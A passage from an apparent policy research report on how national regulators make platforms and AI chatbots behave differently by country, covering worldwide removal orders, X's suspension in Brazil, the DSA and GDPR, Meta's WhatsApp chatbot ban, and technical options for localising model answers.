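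In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, also from 2019, an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf" and a "traitor". Such insults are legal in many countries. The CJEU ruled only that the EU's law on electronic commerce did not prohibit a worldwide removal order. It left the Austrian courts to decide whether to issue one, within the limits of international law. As far as Keller knows, they never did so in this case.

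In April 2024, an Australian judge temporarily ordered X to hide posts from users worldwide. The posts showed an 11-second video of an attacker stabbing a bishop during a church service in New South Wales on 15 April. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had asked several companies to deal with the video. Meta and Reddit removed the posts she had identified from their platforms altogether, according to her *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X agreed only to hide 65 posts from users with Australian IP addresses. The Commissioner argued that this was not enough because many Australians use VPNs, and she obtained the temporary injunction on 22 April.

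On 13 May the court refused to extend the injunction. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett agreed with the Commissioner that "removal" meant making the video inaccessible to everyone physically in Australia, including people with VPNs. But the law required only "all reasonable steps" towards that result, and he did not think these included a worldwide block. Such a requirement would have let an Australian official decide what people all over the world could see, violating the "comity of nations", the principle that a state leaves other countries' affairs to their own governments. Expert witnesses for both sides also agreed that no American court would enforce the injunction. The ruling was preliminary, based on the Commissioner's chances of winning a full trial, and she later dropped the case, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk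 says he won a battle for free speech in court*.

Meta and Reddit had voluntarily removed the video worldwide, which the judge would not order X to do. They lost little by removing it, since few of their users would miss it. In the previous section's model, G was close to zero or even negative. G would be higher for an order to hide criticism of a president. Demands for worldwide removal seem most likely to succeed when many countries already disapprove of the content, which is also the reasoning behind the Canadian judgment.

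### The suspension of X in Brazil

In 2024, Brazil could enforce its orders against X without a foreign court because it could block the whole service. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Many belonged to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders illegal censorship, and the company left some of the accounts up. On 17 August, X announced it was closing its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened its legal representative with arrest.

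Moraes then gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. On 30 August, after the deadline had passed, he told internet providers to block X until it obeyed his earlier orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative. People who used a VPN to get around the block risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, upheld the suspension on 2 September. The court also took 18.35 million reais from Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, to cover X's unpaid fines.

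X gave in within weeks. By late September it had blocked the accounts and named a representative, and it later paid fines totalling 28.6 million reais, a little over $5 million. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October.

The model predicts this outcome. X already had the software to hide accounts in one country, so complying only in Brazil cost it almost nothing. Before the block, X could refuse and hope to avoid one, but once the block began, X lost users in one of its larger markets each day it kept refusing. However, the case does not isolate the effect of market access. The fines and the seizure of Starlink's money would have hurt Musk even without the block, and having an office with staff in Brazil had exposed X to threats that a company with no presence there would not face.

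Nothing suggests that X changed its rules for the rest of the world as a result. Keller writes that the dispute was mainly about compliance inside Brazil and that it is unclear how far it concerned other countries. Several platforms have reportedly received worldwide removal orders from Brazil, and some have challenged them in American courts. Keller doubts that such challenges achieve much in practice, because the country that issues an order can enforce it by threatening employees, seizing assets or cutting off access.

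X's conduct elsewhere also makes it hard to explain its refusal in Brazil as a matter of principle. Çetinkaya and Elmas report that in 2025 X withheld the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition mayor of Istanbul, who had 10 million followers.

### The Digital Services Act and speech outside Europe

A law can affect speech abroad without requiring removals there. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which now also applies to ChatGPT, requires platforms to act on notices of illegal content, explain their decisions and let users appeal. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. A platform's own speech rules are nearly always the same in every country, so if a company tightens them to avoid a European fine, the posts it deletes disappear for Americans too.

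Some American legal scholars expect this to happen. Republicans in Congress, including Jim Jordan, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, have attacked the law as censorship of Americans. The code of conduct on hate speech that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the EU in 2016, when they feared new legislation, is a precedent. The companies promised to review most valid notices within 24 hours and to check the posts against their own rules and, where necessary, national law. Posts deleted under the companies' own rules were removed worldwide.

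Keller rejects the charge of censorship. The DSA's duties cover only services offered in the EU, and under one of its recitals (explanatory passages at the start of the law), removal orders should reach no further than strictly necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, assured Jordan in a letter that the law has no force outside the EU. But Keller accepts that Europe may now export more speech rules than any other region, because companies find it simpler and cheaper to moderate the same way everywhere. She predicted "major spillover effects" in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's new Digital Services Act and the Rest of the World* (2022), some of them harmful, such as private concessions that platforms might make to European regulators.

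Much of the disagreement is therefore about who is responsible. If an American company deletes an American's post under a rule it adopted to satisfy the EU, Jordan blames the EU, while Keller blames the company's wish to save money. How often this happens is a factual question, and forecasts differ.

In Verfassungsblog's *Will the DSA have the Brussels Effect?* (2024), Martin Husovec and Jennifer Urban expected the DSA to have a modest effect outside Europe. They observed that companies had let only Europeans switch off personalised recommendations, an option the DSA requires, so dividing the market could not be very difficult. The right to appeal whenever a platform makes a post less visible is expensive, and companies are unlikely to grant it where no law requires it. Appeals to an independent body cannot work in countries that have no such bodies. Companies might also fear that adopting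 European rules abroad would encourage other governments to make them compulsory (P in the previous section).

They thought that procedures for handling complaints were more likely to spread, since a company that has built a system for Europe may not want to run a second one. An American copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, had a similar influence for 25 years. Platforms used its procedure for removing pirated material to handle other complaints in other countries.

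In *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, Schramm (2025) doubts that even a worldwide change would spread much European law. The DSA contains few precise standards and mostly requires companies to be fair, transparent and proportionate and to respect fundamental rights, leaving them to work out what this means. Schramm expects them to choose interpretations that suit their business. They might then apply these everywhere and present them as approved by the EU, while hardly changing their core practices. The same could happen with AI if a government demanded that a chatbot be "fair" or "balanced" without specifying a test.

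### What the DSA's database can show

The DSA also requires platforms to give users a reason for each decision to restrict their content, and to send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. The platforms applied 99.13% of the decisions across the whole EU or the European Economic Area, which adds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported many decisions for particular countries. Germany had the most, with 588,000, followed by France and Italy.

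This is weaker evidence that platforms prefer uniform rules than it looks, because three companies, TikTok, Facebook and Pinterest, filed about 92% of the statements. Most decisions also enforce the platforms' own rules, which were uniform before the DSA existed. The remaining 0.87% is still almost four million decisions, so country-by-country moderation is common in absolute terms.

The database also lacks much of the relevant information. Platforms do not have to file a statement when they remove something because a court or public authority ordered it, so the cases most like those of Yahoo and X in Brazil may be missing. The entries do not include the post itself or, in this sample, its language. The companies report their own decisions, and not always reliably. X claimed in the database to moderate entirely by hand, but its transparency reports mentioned automated tools.

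Above all, the database records where in Europe a decision applied, but not whether the post also disappeared in Brazil or the United States, so its figures are compatible with both Jordan's view and Keller's. Testing those views would require data on what the same platforms removed outside Europe before and after the DSA took effect, which the law does not make companies publish.

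## Platform features and data practices: what firms changed and for whom

It is much easier to compare how websites treat people's privacy inside and outside Europe than to compare what platforms delete. Privacy policies are public, and a researcher with a server in another country can count the advertising companies that a page contacts when it loads there.

### Privacy policies before and after the GDPR

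In spring 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Google and Facebook announced new privacy terms and applied them to users everywhere, including Americans, whom the law did not cover. Many commentators saw this as the Brussels effect. Two such prominent companies may not be typical. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) checked whether other American online services had done the same.

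He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites once a week from late November 2017 to October 2019, starting about six months before the GDPR took effect. He measured the changes with text analysis and machine learning, and coded some of the policies by hand to see how much protection they gave. He also interviewed privacy professionals informally.

A large share of the American services rewrote their policies around the time of the GDPR, but only a small minority adopted a GDPR-compliant policy for all their users. Most of the companies that made changes to comply with the GDPR deliberately limited the scope of at least some of those changes. As a result, most services promised Europeans more than they promised Americans.

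Frankenreiter's results suggest that the minority of firms that complied worldwide had motives other than avoiding the cost of separate versions. He notes that companies in general may adopt a strict standard everywhere to attract customers who will pay more for a better product, or to look virtuous. If these firms had such motives, their worldwide changes were voluntary.

Frankenreiter argues that a company's motive for following EU rules everywhere affects whether anyone in the United States has reason to object. If cost forces the company to do so, Europe is in effect regulating dealings between American companies and American customers, even where both would prefer American rules. If the company expects to profit from offering more privacy, American lawmakers have lost nothing. He adds that the evidence for cost-driven effects was mostly anecdotal before his study. He reads even Vogel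 as claiming that manufacturers lobbied for rules like California's elsewhere, not that California's rules alone changed the cars sold in other states.

Privacy policies are easy to adapt to local law, because a company can add a section that applies only to Europeans. Writing that section costs little, although honouring the rights in it takes staff and software. The study also measures what companies promise, since outsiders often cannot see what a company does with its data.

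### Trackers seen from ten countries

Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, counted websites' connections to trackers, meaning the advertising networks, social networks and other outside companies that follow people from site to site. They loaded 525 globally popular websites from servers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and California, and did the same with the 525 most popular sites in each country.

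The globally popular sites made 50.5% fewer tracker connections on average when visited from the two EU countries than from the other eight. They therefore treated Europeans differently, as most of the privacy policies in Frankenreiter's sample did.

A website can ask for consent to tracking in every country, only where it thinks the law requires it, or nowhere. Yu and colleagues found that 28% of the globally popular sites showed a consent banner in all ten countries studied, which they call a moderate Brussels effect. The other 72% showed banners in only some countries or in none. A site without banners may have no trackers that need consent, or it may be breaking the law, and earlier studies found such violations to be common. Yu and colleagues describe EU law as primarily a "Brussels shield" because it mostly protects people inside the EU.

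Even the 28% may overstate the EU's influence. Seven of the ten countries require websites to get consent before tracking, and Australia's regulator suggests a banner that lets people opt out. A site that shows a banner in Brazil may be following Brazilian law or using one design for all the countries that have such laws.

The written laws do not explain the differences well. Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea all require prior consent, as Germany and Spain do. But Yu and colleagues found no major enforcement actions in India, Singapore or South Africa, and Brazil had mostly penalised data breaches, not tracking. South Korea had acted in a few prominent cases. EU authorities had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. Yu and colleagues conclude that strong enforcement is key. In the decision model, these countries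 have similar rules but very different values of q, the chance that refusing has consequences, which here are mostly fines rather than a block.

This is plausible, but the study cannot prove it. Only two of the ten countries are in the EU, and they differ from the others in more than enforcement. The non-EU average also includes Australia and California, which had the most tracking and let companies track people until they object, so some of the gap comes from the type of law. The study also compared countries, not the same sites before and after a law, so it cannot show what the websites would have done without the GDPR.

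Counting connections can overstate tracking. A tracker gets no data from a visit if the page never contacts it, but a page may also contact a tracker and attach a request to discard the data. The 50.5% gap also depends on what visitors click. When 36 of the sites were tested from Germany, leaving the banner alone reduced trackers by 48.5%, so Europeans who click "accept" to dismiss the banner probably lose much of the protection.

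### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Both studies compare many firms, which makes it hard to see why any one firm acted as it did. Between December 2025 and October 2026, several governments made nearly the same demand of a single company, Meta, about its messaging service WhatsApp. The orders came at different times, so it is possible to see what each one changed.

Businesses such as travel agents connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. AI developers used it too, so people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke in WhatsApp. Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, in October 2024. A year later it changed its terms to exclude any developer whose main service on WhatsApp was an AI assistant. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026. Businesses could still use AI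 for tasks such as customer support.

On 24 December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated a possible abuse of market power. Its *A576* (2025) based the case on an EU treaty rule that applies in all 27 member states, but the order dealt only with effects in Italy. Meta complied only there, telling developers in early January that phone numbers with Italy's country code, +39, were exempt from the ban. Foo, writing for Reuters, quoted the co-founder of the company behind Poke, who said Meta should have suspended the policy "worldwide, not just in Italy".

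Meta kept the ban in the rest of the EU until March, even though the Italian decision was made under EU law and regulators in countries such as France and Spain could use the same reasoning. The European Commission had also been investigating the ban since December.

On 12 January, after complaints from the companies behind the AI assistants Luzia and Zapia, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp's ban on third-party chatbots or pay 250,000 reais (about $45,000) a day. The ban took effect three days later, but its terms exempted users with an "Italian or Brazilian country code", according to 9to5Mac's *Meta reverses WhatsApp’s third-party chatbot ban in Italy and Brazil*.

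Meta also went to a Brazilian federal court, which suspended CADE's order later that month. This let Meta apply the ban in Brazil, and some chatbots lost access. The judge reversed the suspension on 3 March. The next day Gomes, the CADE commissioner handling Meta's appeal, voted to keep the order in *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*. He added that Meta had to make sure the excluded chatbots could return.

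Meta's main defence was that AI assistants put a load on WhatsApp that it was not designed to handle, and that the assistants had been involved in three outages. Gomes replied that Meta had given no technical evidence linking them to the outages, and pointed out that nobody had reported damage to WhatsApp in Italy, where the assistants were still running. By complying in Italy, Meta had given the Brazilian authority an argument against it. This is rare visible evidence for P, the cost of the further demands that giving in may encourage.

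### From a ban to a fee

Meta then began charging for the access it had been ordered to provide. According to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*, developers in Italy had to pay about $0.069 for each message their assistant sent, starting on 16 February. A user who received ten messages a day would cost the developer about $21 a month, on top of the cost of running the model. OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft had already left WhatsApp because of the ban.

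In March, Meta made the same offer in the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA) and in Brazil. The European Commission had sent Meta formal objections in February and was considering an order of its own. The Commission decided that the fee amounted in practice to a ban, and in April it announced that it planned to make Meta restore access. Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta offered a month of free access in May.

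The Commission was not satisfied, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the conditions that applied before October 2025, including free access, within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes this as only the second such order under its current competition rules. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, say the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August.

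In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a service for free that many European businesses pay for. Meta had told CADE that it charged businesses for some messages, such as marketing messages, but not for replies to customers, because it expected the same businesses to send paid messages too. AI assistants send almost only replies. Meta's complaint has become stronger since 1 October 2026, when it began charging other businesses for replies as well.

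CADE also objected to the fee. Its January order had prohibited new terms with effects similar to the ban's, even indirect ones. Meta argued that the order did not rule out charging and its price was reasonable. According to Baptista's *Analysis of the WhatsApp case before CADE*, CADE concluded that the fee could restrict access indirectly and kept the daily fine in force.

Turkey was the third country to act alone. The Turkish Competition Authority required Meta to admit rival assistants on terms that did not make their work harder, either in practice or economically (*It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure*, 5 June 2026). The wording seems designed to prevent a fee like the one Meta charged developers in Italy from February to May.

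Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists the results by telephone country code. On 15 October 2026, the position was as follows:

| Users' country code | Order to admit rivals | When Meta began charging rivals | Position on 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 2025, by the national authority | 16 February 2026 | Free since 13 May |
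| Brazil | January 2026, by the national authority | 11 March 2026 | Open, but Meta still charges |
| Rest of the EEA | June 2026, by the European Commission | 11 March 2026 | Free since 13 May |
| Turkey | May 2026, by the national authority | Never | Free from 15 October |
| All other countries | None that Meta recognises | Not applicable | Rivals barred |

Rivals could therefore reach users in 32 countries. The ban remained elsewhere because Meta's terms allow general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it. After ten months of orders, Meta had not changed its policy worldwide.

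The European Commission and Brazil's competition authority, CADE, both thought the fee could keep rivals out, but only the Commission got rid of it. The size of the possible fines may be one reason. The Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply, which for Meta would be more than $20 million. Brazil's daily fine is about $45,000. The Commission can also impose a separate fine of up to 10% of annual turnover.

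Developers pay to reach WhatsApp users in Brazil but not in Turkey. Market size does not explain the difference, since Brazil has about 148 million WhatsApp users, more than Turkey's entire population. Turkey's order was more explicit about economic obstacles, and it came after Meta had already dropped the fee in Europe. Either could explain the different outcomes, as could the penalties or a continuing legal dispute in Brazil.

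### Why Meta could comply country by country

Complying in one country at a time was easy for Meta. Every WhatsApp account has a phone number with a country code, so Meta did not need to estimate anyone's location from an IP address, and a VPN does not change the code. The method is still imprecise, since an Italian living in Paris keeps free access to ChatGPT on WhatsApp while someone in Rome with a Brazilian number does not, but the regulators seem to have accepted it. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said the Commission was asking Meta only to return to what it had done until January, not for a new technical solution.

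A worldwide change would have cost Meta much more, because it would have had to admit competitors to its own assistant in every market. In the model's terms, D was close to zero and G was large, so the model correctly predicts that Meta would make an exception wherever a regulator forced it to, and nowhere else. This result is weak evidence of how a company would respond if separate versions were expensive. It is also weak evidence of what a threat to block a service can achieve, since all these regulators relied on fines. Their orders named Meta's subsidiaries in Italy, Brazil and Turkey. A developer with no office or assets in a country has less to fear from its fines.

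The dispute was also about access to a platform, not how a model behaves, and no assistant had to answer a question differently in Italy. Meta only had to deliver or refuse messages according to the number they were sent to, which it could do without changing any model. A developer that has to change answers on a particular subject must first recognise which requests concern that subject. Compliance with such a requirement is also harder to check, because a user who gets an altered answer may never notice, whereas Luzia and Zapia knew at once when Meta shut them out and had a commercial reason to complain.

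Meta had reacted differently to an earlier Turkish order. In February 2024 the competition authority told Meta to stop combining data from Instagram and Threads, its rival to X. Meta responded by suspending Threads in Turkey, according to Mondaq. The authority later approved a relaunch under binding commitments, which are changes a company offers and a regulator then makes compulsory. Separating the data of two connected services for one country is probably harder than adding a telephone code to a list. Threads was also less than a year old, so Meta had less to lose by leaving.

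## How a model can be made to behave differently in one country

Meta could let rival assistants back into WhatsApp in Italy without altering any model, but a developer that has to change a chatbot's answers in one country must choose where the local version splits off from the global one. Siegmann and Anderljung call this the forking point. The split can happen at five main points. Splitting at any of the three latest leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer can add or remove the change quickly. Splitting at either of the two earliest produces a second model.

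### From an off switch to a second model

At the latest stage, the developer turns off a feature, such as image generation or voice, for users in the country. xAI's geo-block on certain Grok image requests in January 2026 came close to this. Turning a feature off takes little engineering and works well, because a feature that nobody can use cannot produce illegal output. The main drawback is that users also lose the feature's lawful uses. This method suits a rule against an entire function, but it does not help with a rule against insulting the president, because a chatbot has no separate function for talking about presidents.

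A developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. For one country, it might add the local emergency number or an instruction to tell users they are talking to a machine. The text costs almost nothing to write, but the developer pays to process it with every message and has to test it again with every new model.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then the instructions of companies that build on its models, and then the user's. A user who tells ChatGPT to ignore its local instructions should therefore fail. Some users succeed anyway through clever wording, known as jailbreaking, and the same model can follow an instruction in one conversation and miss it in the next.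 A system prompt is good enough for tone, notices and local information, where an occasional lapse does little harm, but risky where the law punishes every lapse.

An output filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that checks the request or the answer and can block it. The developer needs examples of forbidden and permitted text in the local languages, computing power to check every message, and staff to handle complaints. A user who gets around the main model's restrictions may still be blocked by the filter. Filters suit bans on things that are fairly easy to recognise, such as a symbol, a name or instructions for making a bomb. They cannot make a one-sided answer balanced, because they can only let it through or stop it.

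Post-training can change the answer itself. The developer trains the finished model further on examples of the behaviour it wants and uses the resulting weights only in that country. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses post-training for local versions because retraining its models would cost too much. This method can teach a model a dialect or a political outlook. The developer has to pay for examples, training, tests and separate capacity to run the variant, and must repeat most of the work when a new model replaces the old one.

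The results are also less predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not fully behave as intended. Training cannot cover every situation, and it sometimes accidentally teaches unwanted behaviour. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. A variant for one small country would have the same problems and would probably be tested less.

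The earliest point at which a developer can make one country's version of a model different is in the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns. To remove certain facts, the developer would have to leave out the relevant text and train a second model from the beginning, and a chatbot with web search could still look those facts up. Adding local material has limits too. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites figures for Meta's Llama 3, which learned from 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Only about 8% of them came from multilingual text outside English, and one small country's writing would be a tiny fraction of that. Changing the pretraining data makes sense for rules about the data itself, such as copyright or personal data, but a government that cares only about answers has little reason to require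 it.

In the earlier numerical example, a filter cost 2 and separate training cost 60. A post-trained variant would cost something in between, so a developer in a large market can afford one for many requirements that a filter cannot meet. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to make a developer change what its chatbot says worldwide. In a small market, even a variant may cost more than the users are worth to the developer, which may leave or offer a crude filter instead.

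### How a provider decides where a user is

Whichever layer it chooses, the provider has to decide for each user whether the local version applies. It can use several signals, each of which misclassifies different users.

| Signal | What it shows | Whom it misplaces or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address | Where the connection appears to come from | VPN users, and some travellers whose phones connect through their home network |
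| Account country | What the user entered when signing up | People who have since moved, and anyone who enters a false country |
| Phone number | Which country issued the number | Emigrants who keep their old number |
| Payment card | Where the user's bank is | Foreign residents with cards from home, and everyone who uses a free version |
| App store | The country of the user's store account | People who keep an old store account, and everyone who uses a browser |

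The best signal to use depends on how the law defines a user in the country. The Australian judge in the X case read the law as covering everyone physically in Australia. The network address is the closest match for that definition, although a VPN can hide a user's real location. The payment card would be a better signal for a rule that protects a country's residents wherever they travel.

A provider that combines signals will still misclassify some users. If it applies the local rules whenever any one signal points to the country, few people there will escape them, but emigrants who kept their old phone number will have their answers censored abroad. If it requires all the signals to agree, a person in the country can get the global version by using a foreign SIM card.

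All this assumes that the provider deals with the user directly. Many people use a model through another company's product, which sends their messages over an API, a connection between two pieces of software. The provider sees the network address of that company's server, not the user's. OpenAI acknowledges that its model cannot detect whether a separate end user is behind such a request. When someone in Brazil uses an Irish company's app built on an American model, the American provider may see only an Irish business customer.

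The provider could require its business customers to report each user's country or to apply local filters themselves, but it would then depend on their honesty. A government can instead regulate the company that runs the app. Siegmann and Anderljung mention a similar proposal by the EU's member states, under which only the company that put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would have had to meet the rules. If rules on chatbot answers worked this way, a regulator would have to pursue many small companies, some with no assets in the country. None of these methods works on a model whose weights have been published.

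### Why language is a poor proxy for country

The language of a question may look like an easier signal, since every message has one and a VPN does not hide it. Chatbots already seem to use language to infer which country a question is about, without any government asking for this. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, tax filing and freedom of expression, with no clue to which country was meant. They gave each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four American and three Chinese, under three system-prompt conditions. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's institutions each one was based on.

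Without an added system prompt, the American models assumed Chinese institutions in 42.9% of their answers to Chinese prompts and 0.4% of their answers to English ones. For the Chinese models, the figures were 61.7% and 7.8%. English prompts more often produced an answer about the United States, a comparison of several countries or a statement of general principles. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed American institutions, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese ones. All seven models showed the same tendency.

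A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance may therefore get China's rules. English speakers outside the United States have a similar problem. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax advice that was based on American law, and they recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is, or at least state which country its answer applies to.

The audit covers only two languages, and its prompts give much less detail than real questions do. Neither the questions nor the system prompts named a country, so the results do not show that a system prompt stating the user's location would fail.

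If a developer used language to decide who gets a restricted version, a restriction on answers in Turkish would affect Turkish speakers in Germany but not someone in Istanbul who asked in English. Local versions based on language are also harder to detect, because differences between a chatbot's answers in two languages may come from its training data rather than a government's demand. Wang and Suresh could not rule out hidden local instructions in the four models they reached through an API, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

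### OpenAI's localisation policy

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered to provide citizens of partner countries with versions of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, through its OpenAI for Countries programme. On 6 February 2026, it published a policy on what such versions may change, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026).

ChatGPT's language, accent and tone may vary, and a version for schools may follow the local curriculum and teaching methods. ChatGPT may also omit or add information to comply with local law. But localisation must not change the substance or balance of the facts presented. Users everywhere should have easy access to reliable information that affects their safety.

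Some limits apply to every use of OpenAI's models, including versions made for governments. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic processes.

The most specific promise is that when ChatGPT removes something from an answer for legal reasons, it will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself, and that it will also identify anything it has added. A user in a country with strict speech laws would then at least know when to look elsewhere.

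Removing a fact from an answer changes its substance, so these promises are consistent only if the law counts as an exception. The *Model Spec* of October 2025 includes one: localisation should not override its main rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy does not repeat those words, but it would not need the notices if OpenAI never removed anything. OpenAI may therefore leave out facts to comply with the law, but promises to tell users when it does. It gives no test for deciding which legal demands to accept. Its rules against persecution and interference in civic life could justify refusing some demands, but OpenAI would decide when those rules apply.

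The promises on balance and notices cover only products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. According to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI encourages its API customers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but does not require it, because the principles may not make sense in every case. The company adds that users can always turn to its consumer products. A government that buys a version for its staff may therefore be able to get changes that OpenAI would not make to the public product.

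### The Emirati and Estonian versions

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported in Semafor that the company was working on a version of its chatbot for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an AI group chaired by the country's national security adviser. His sources said the chatbot would be adapted to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him it was for the Emirati government to use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were not final, and the content restrictions were only a possibility.

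The public in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, which would show a notice when Emirati law prohibited an answer. This arrangement fits the policy's distinction between consumer products and other products. A government version with a royalist outlook would be hard to reconcile with the rule requiring balance, but that rule may not apply to it.

Later announcements do not show that OpenAI has delivered such a version. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes agreements signed on 2 November 2026 that cover government, investment and energy. In one project, OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications against Abu Dhabi's rules, and a first pilot is running on food imports. Under a separate five-year deal, a G42 subsidiary will help supply the models to Emirati schools, companies and public bodies. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi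 government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) quotes a senior official saying the partnership began early in 2026. That matches the timing of Albergotti's report but does not confirm what he wrote about the chatbot's politics.

The permit project runs on computers inside the UAE, which puts equipment that OpenAI's service depends on within reach of the Emirati authorities but does not change the model's answers. Albergotti does not mention any threat to block ChatGPT. The UAE was a customer and a source of capital. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion.

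Estonia's AI Leap programme already gives upper secondary students a local app that OpenAI and the University of Tartu built on ChatGPT. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, ordinary ChatGPT responds to a request for an essay on Greek gods with a polished essay, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The app gives brief answers and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. The programme continuously tests it against 19 criteria written by Estonian educational psychologists and adjusts it where it fails to meet them.

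OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* attributes the local version to prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture, and calls it the only such high school deployment in the world. Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes an in-house team that refines the system instructions in response to feedback. Ivo Visak, who heads the programme, told Thian that safety advice also had to be local, so that a student in trouble would see Europe's emergency number, 112, instead of the American 911.

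Most of these are matters of style and local information, which a system prompt handles well. Location is not a problem either, because the students use accounts that come with the programme. But they can still open ordinary ChatGPT when they want a finished essay. Apolitical reports a pilot-year budget of €4 million, half from the state and half from private partners. This covers teacher training and research as well as the app.

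Reports differ on how many students use the app. According to Apolitical, 7,700 students had activated accounts by March 2026, and just under half of them used the app each week. In May, the education minister said that about half of the 20,000 students were using it, according to Fintech Baltic. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its school version of ChatGPT "now reaches over 20,000 students", which seems to count everyone with access rather than only those using it. In November, Eurydice, the EU's information network on education, announced that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools. A randomised trial is testing whether the app helps students learn, with results due later in 2026.

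As a partner that contributed money and expertise, Estonia got a noticeably different chatbot for a language with about a million speakers. This shows that a local version is feasible for a very small country, but it doesn't show what would happen if such a country demanded one against a developer's wishes. Not all of OpenAI's agreements with governments aim to produce a different chatbot. The partnership with Chile that OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026 covers AI adoption in public administration, training for civil servants and help for startups.

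### One demand, met by a filter and by post-training

Suppose a country bans chatbots from insulting its president but allows criticism and news reporting. People there send a chatbot a million messages a day, and 1,000 of them would lead to an illegal answer. The figures here and below are invented.

The developer first tries a filter that catches 95% of unlawful answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of lawful ones. It blocks 950 insults and misses 50, perhaps because they use a nickname or are written as poems. It also blocks 4,995 lawful answers, such as a translation of an opposition speech or an explanation of the insult law. Unlawful answers are so rare that about five out of six blocked answers are lawful, even though the filter is right more than 99% of the time.

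If the regulator fines the developer for every insult, the developer will make the filter stricter. A stricter filter that catches 99% of insults but wrongly blocks 2% of lawful answers would miss 10 of the 1,000 insults a day and block nearly 20,000 lawful answers. It would still not apply to users whom the provider has placed in another country. If 2% of the messages come through foreign VPNs, the filter never checks about 20 of the 1,000 insults.

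The developer could instead post-train a variant on several thousand example conversations in which the model declines to mock the president but summarises his opponents' criticism, translates their speeches and explains the law. Since the variant can take context into account, it may avoid many of the filter's mistakes. But it may also overgeneralise and decline jokes about other countries' leaders, or leave a corruption trial out of the president's biography. A jailbreak may still get an insult out of it, and the same request may produce a refusal one day and an insult the next.

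Users can also find out about the restriction more easily with a filter than with the variant. A filter records each block, so the developer can count the blocks, review complaints and show the kind of notice OpenAI promises. The variant has to write any notice itself. If it has learned to describe the president without mentioning the trial, it will probably give no notice, and the user will see what looks like a complete answer.

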